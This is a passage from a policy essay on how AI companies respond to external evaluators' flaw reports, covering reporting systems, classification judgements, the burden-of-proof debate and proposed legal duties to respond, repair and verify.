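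Some companies may also have been silent because a report never reached the right team. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know about the existing options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of the model and how the user had accessed it, but most of the systems asked only for the model's name. When a flaw affected several companies' models, the person who found it usually had to report it to each company separately. Companies may therefore have failed to act on some of the 154 findings because they never received a usable report, a problem much easier to correct than a decision not to act.

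Timing may also make companies seem less responsive than they are. The reports run to August 2026 and the study came out in mid-November, so companies had less than three months to respond to the latest findings. Some fixes take longer than that, especially if they have to wait for the next model.

### How much depends on judgement

The researchers had to decide what counted as one finding. Suppose a report describes a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, and one company announces a fix. A researcher who treats this as one finding could reasonably record it as answered or unanswered, while one who treats it as four would record three with no response.

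Researchers could also disagree about whether a response is "proportionate." A company might block the exact prompts an evaluator reported and leave the underlying weakness in place. Some researchers might accept this as a first step, but stricter ones would call it inadequate.

Such disagreements could change the result somewhat but would probably not overturn it. If a second group of researchers decided that 15 of the 154 silent cases had received an adequate response, the share without one would fall from 86% to 78%. If the researchers had not applied the significant-risk criteria and had kept all 211 adverse findings, the share would have been between 73% and 88%, depending on how companies had responded to the extra 32. The share could fall below half only if there were many fixes that companies did not announce or many responses that the search missed.

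Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that outsiders scrutinise frontier AI less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The new result fits that view, so it would help if researchers more sceptical of outside auditing reclassified a random sample of the findings.

### Who should have to prove what

Some critics think the whole approach is wrong. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that testing makes the public prove that a model is dangerous when the company should have to prove that it is safe. He wants a ban on superintelligence and thinks donors should fund campaigns for that ban instead of funding evaluations.

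Apollo Research once published a plan for how its work would reduce risk. The plan assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after worrying results. Alfour replied that no such regulation existed. The Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* makes the same point, that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. The law has since changed. The EU can now restrict a model, and Illinois will require audits, but most of these powers are new or not yet in force. One binding case among 211 adverse findings suggests that Alfour described practice up to August 2026 fairly accurately.

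The other part concerns what happens when tests find nothing. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating a model as safe by default because evaluators could not show that it was dangerous. Suppose regulators want a safeguard to fail less than once in a thousand attacks, and it has held through 60, far too few to show that it meets this standard. On this evidence, the company can release the model if evaluators have to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it must wait until the safeguard has held through about 3,000 attacks.

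The Belfer Center count strengthens the objection because it suggests that evaluators can meet the burden of proof and still not get a documented result. In the 179 significant cases, evaluators had already found evidence of a hazard, but the public record usually shows no adequate response.

The best reply is that either rule would need tests. A company that had to prove its model safe would submit test results, and someone competent would have to check them. The AI Security Institute sees checking companies' claims as part of its job. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already resemble this arrangement, but a negative review has no set consequence. When METR found one report's argument inadequate in May 2026, no rule required Anthropic to stop using the models until it had a better argument.

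Alfour also claims that evaluations have diverted money and attention from campaigns for stricter laws. Commenters on the essay replied that legislators can more easily require tests if organisations already know how to run them. One compared AI to medicines in the US, where the drug regulator gained much stronger powers in 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. Illinois, too, passed its audit law after several years of voluntary testing. This order of events fits the reply but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows which laws campaigners could have won with the same money and effort.

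Another commenter warned that an evaluator who truthfully tells an official that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may make the official complacent about the next model. METR's October verdict on Anthropic could have this effect on someone who remembers that the risk was "low" but forgets that this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive. Alfour thinks experts' warnings of human extinction justify stopping development until companies can show it is safe. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or the benefits of new models larger, will accept weaker proof. Better tests would leave fewer inconclusive cases, but they can't determine how much proof to demand.

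### Duties to respond, repair and verify

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond to risks more consistently.

A duty to respond would be the easiest to introduce. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, though, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it. A similar rule would have required OpenAI, which stayed silent, to answer SecureBio's finding about biology prompts. The public would have learned more if OpenAI had reported that it had changed the filters, or explained that it deliberately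 allowed some of the requests.

The work would be manageable, since 179 significant findings over 42 months is about four a month for the whole industry. A legal duty might prompt more reports, including weak ones, so the rule would need a threshold like the researchers' significant-risk criteria. It would also need a clear starting date for the deadline. Longpre and colleagues' reporting system could provide that date, because it lets a researcher send the same standardised report to several developers at once.

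Repair is harder to require, because some flaws have no known fix. A developer that can't remove a dangerous weakness could restrict access to the model instead, but not after people have downloaded the weights. Publishing a flaw before the repair is ready can also help attackers. US law handles a similar problem in auditing by keeping a regulator's criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm addresses them within 12 months. AI companies would probably need a much shorter deadline for a jailbreak, but a similar rule would give them a reason to fix it promptly and limit how long they could stay silent.

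The evaluator should then test the repair with new attacks, since a developer could pass a repeat of the old test by blocking only the prompts it had seen. It should also test the next model, because the flaw may return. Both checks require continued access. The escalation route that Charnock and colleagues propose could help an embedded evaluator when the company resists its access or findings, but outsiders would still need a public record to know how the company had responded.

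Under the EU's code, signatories are already asked to tell the AI Office whether and how external evaluators influenced a release. Publishing those statements would achieve part of what a duty to respond would, with little extra work. Illinois could add such a duty to its law without first deciding how safe a model has to be, because an official can check whether a company replied on time without judging the quality of the reply.
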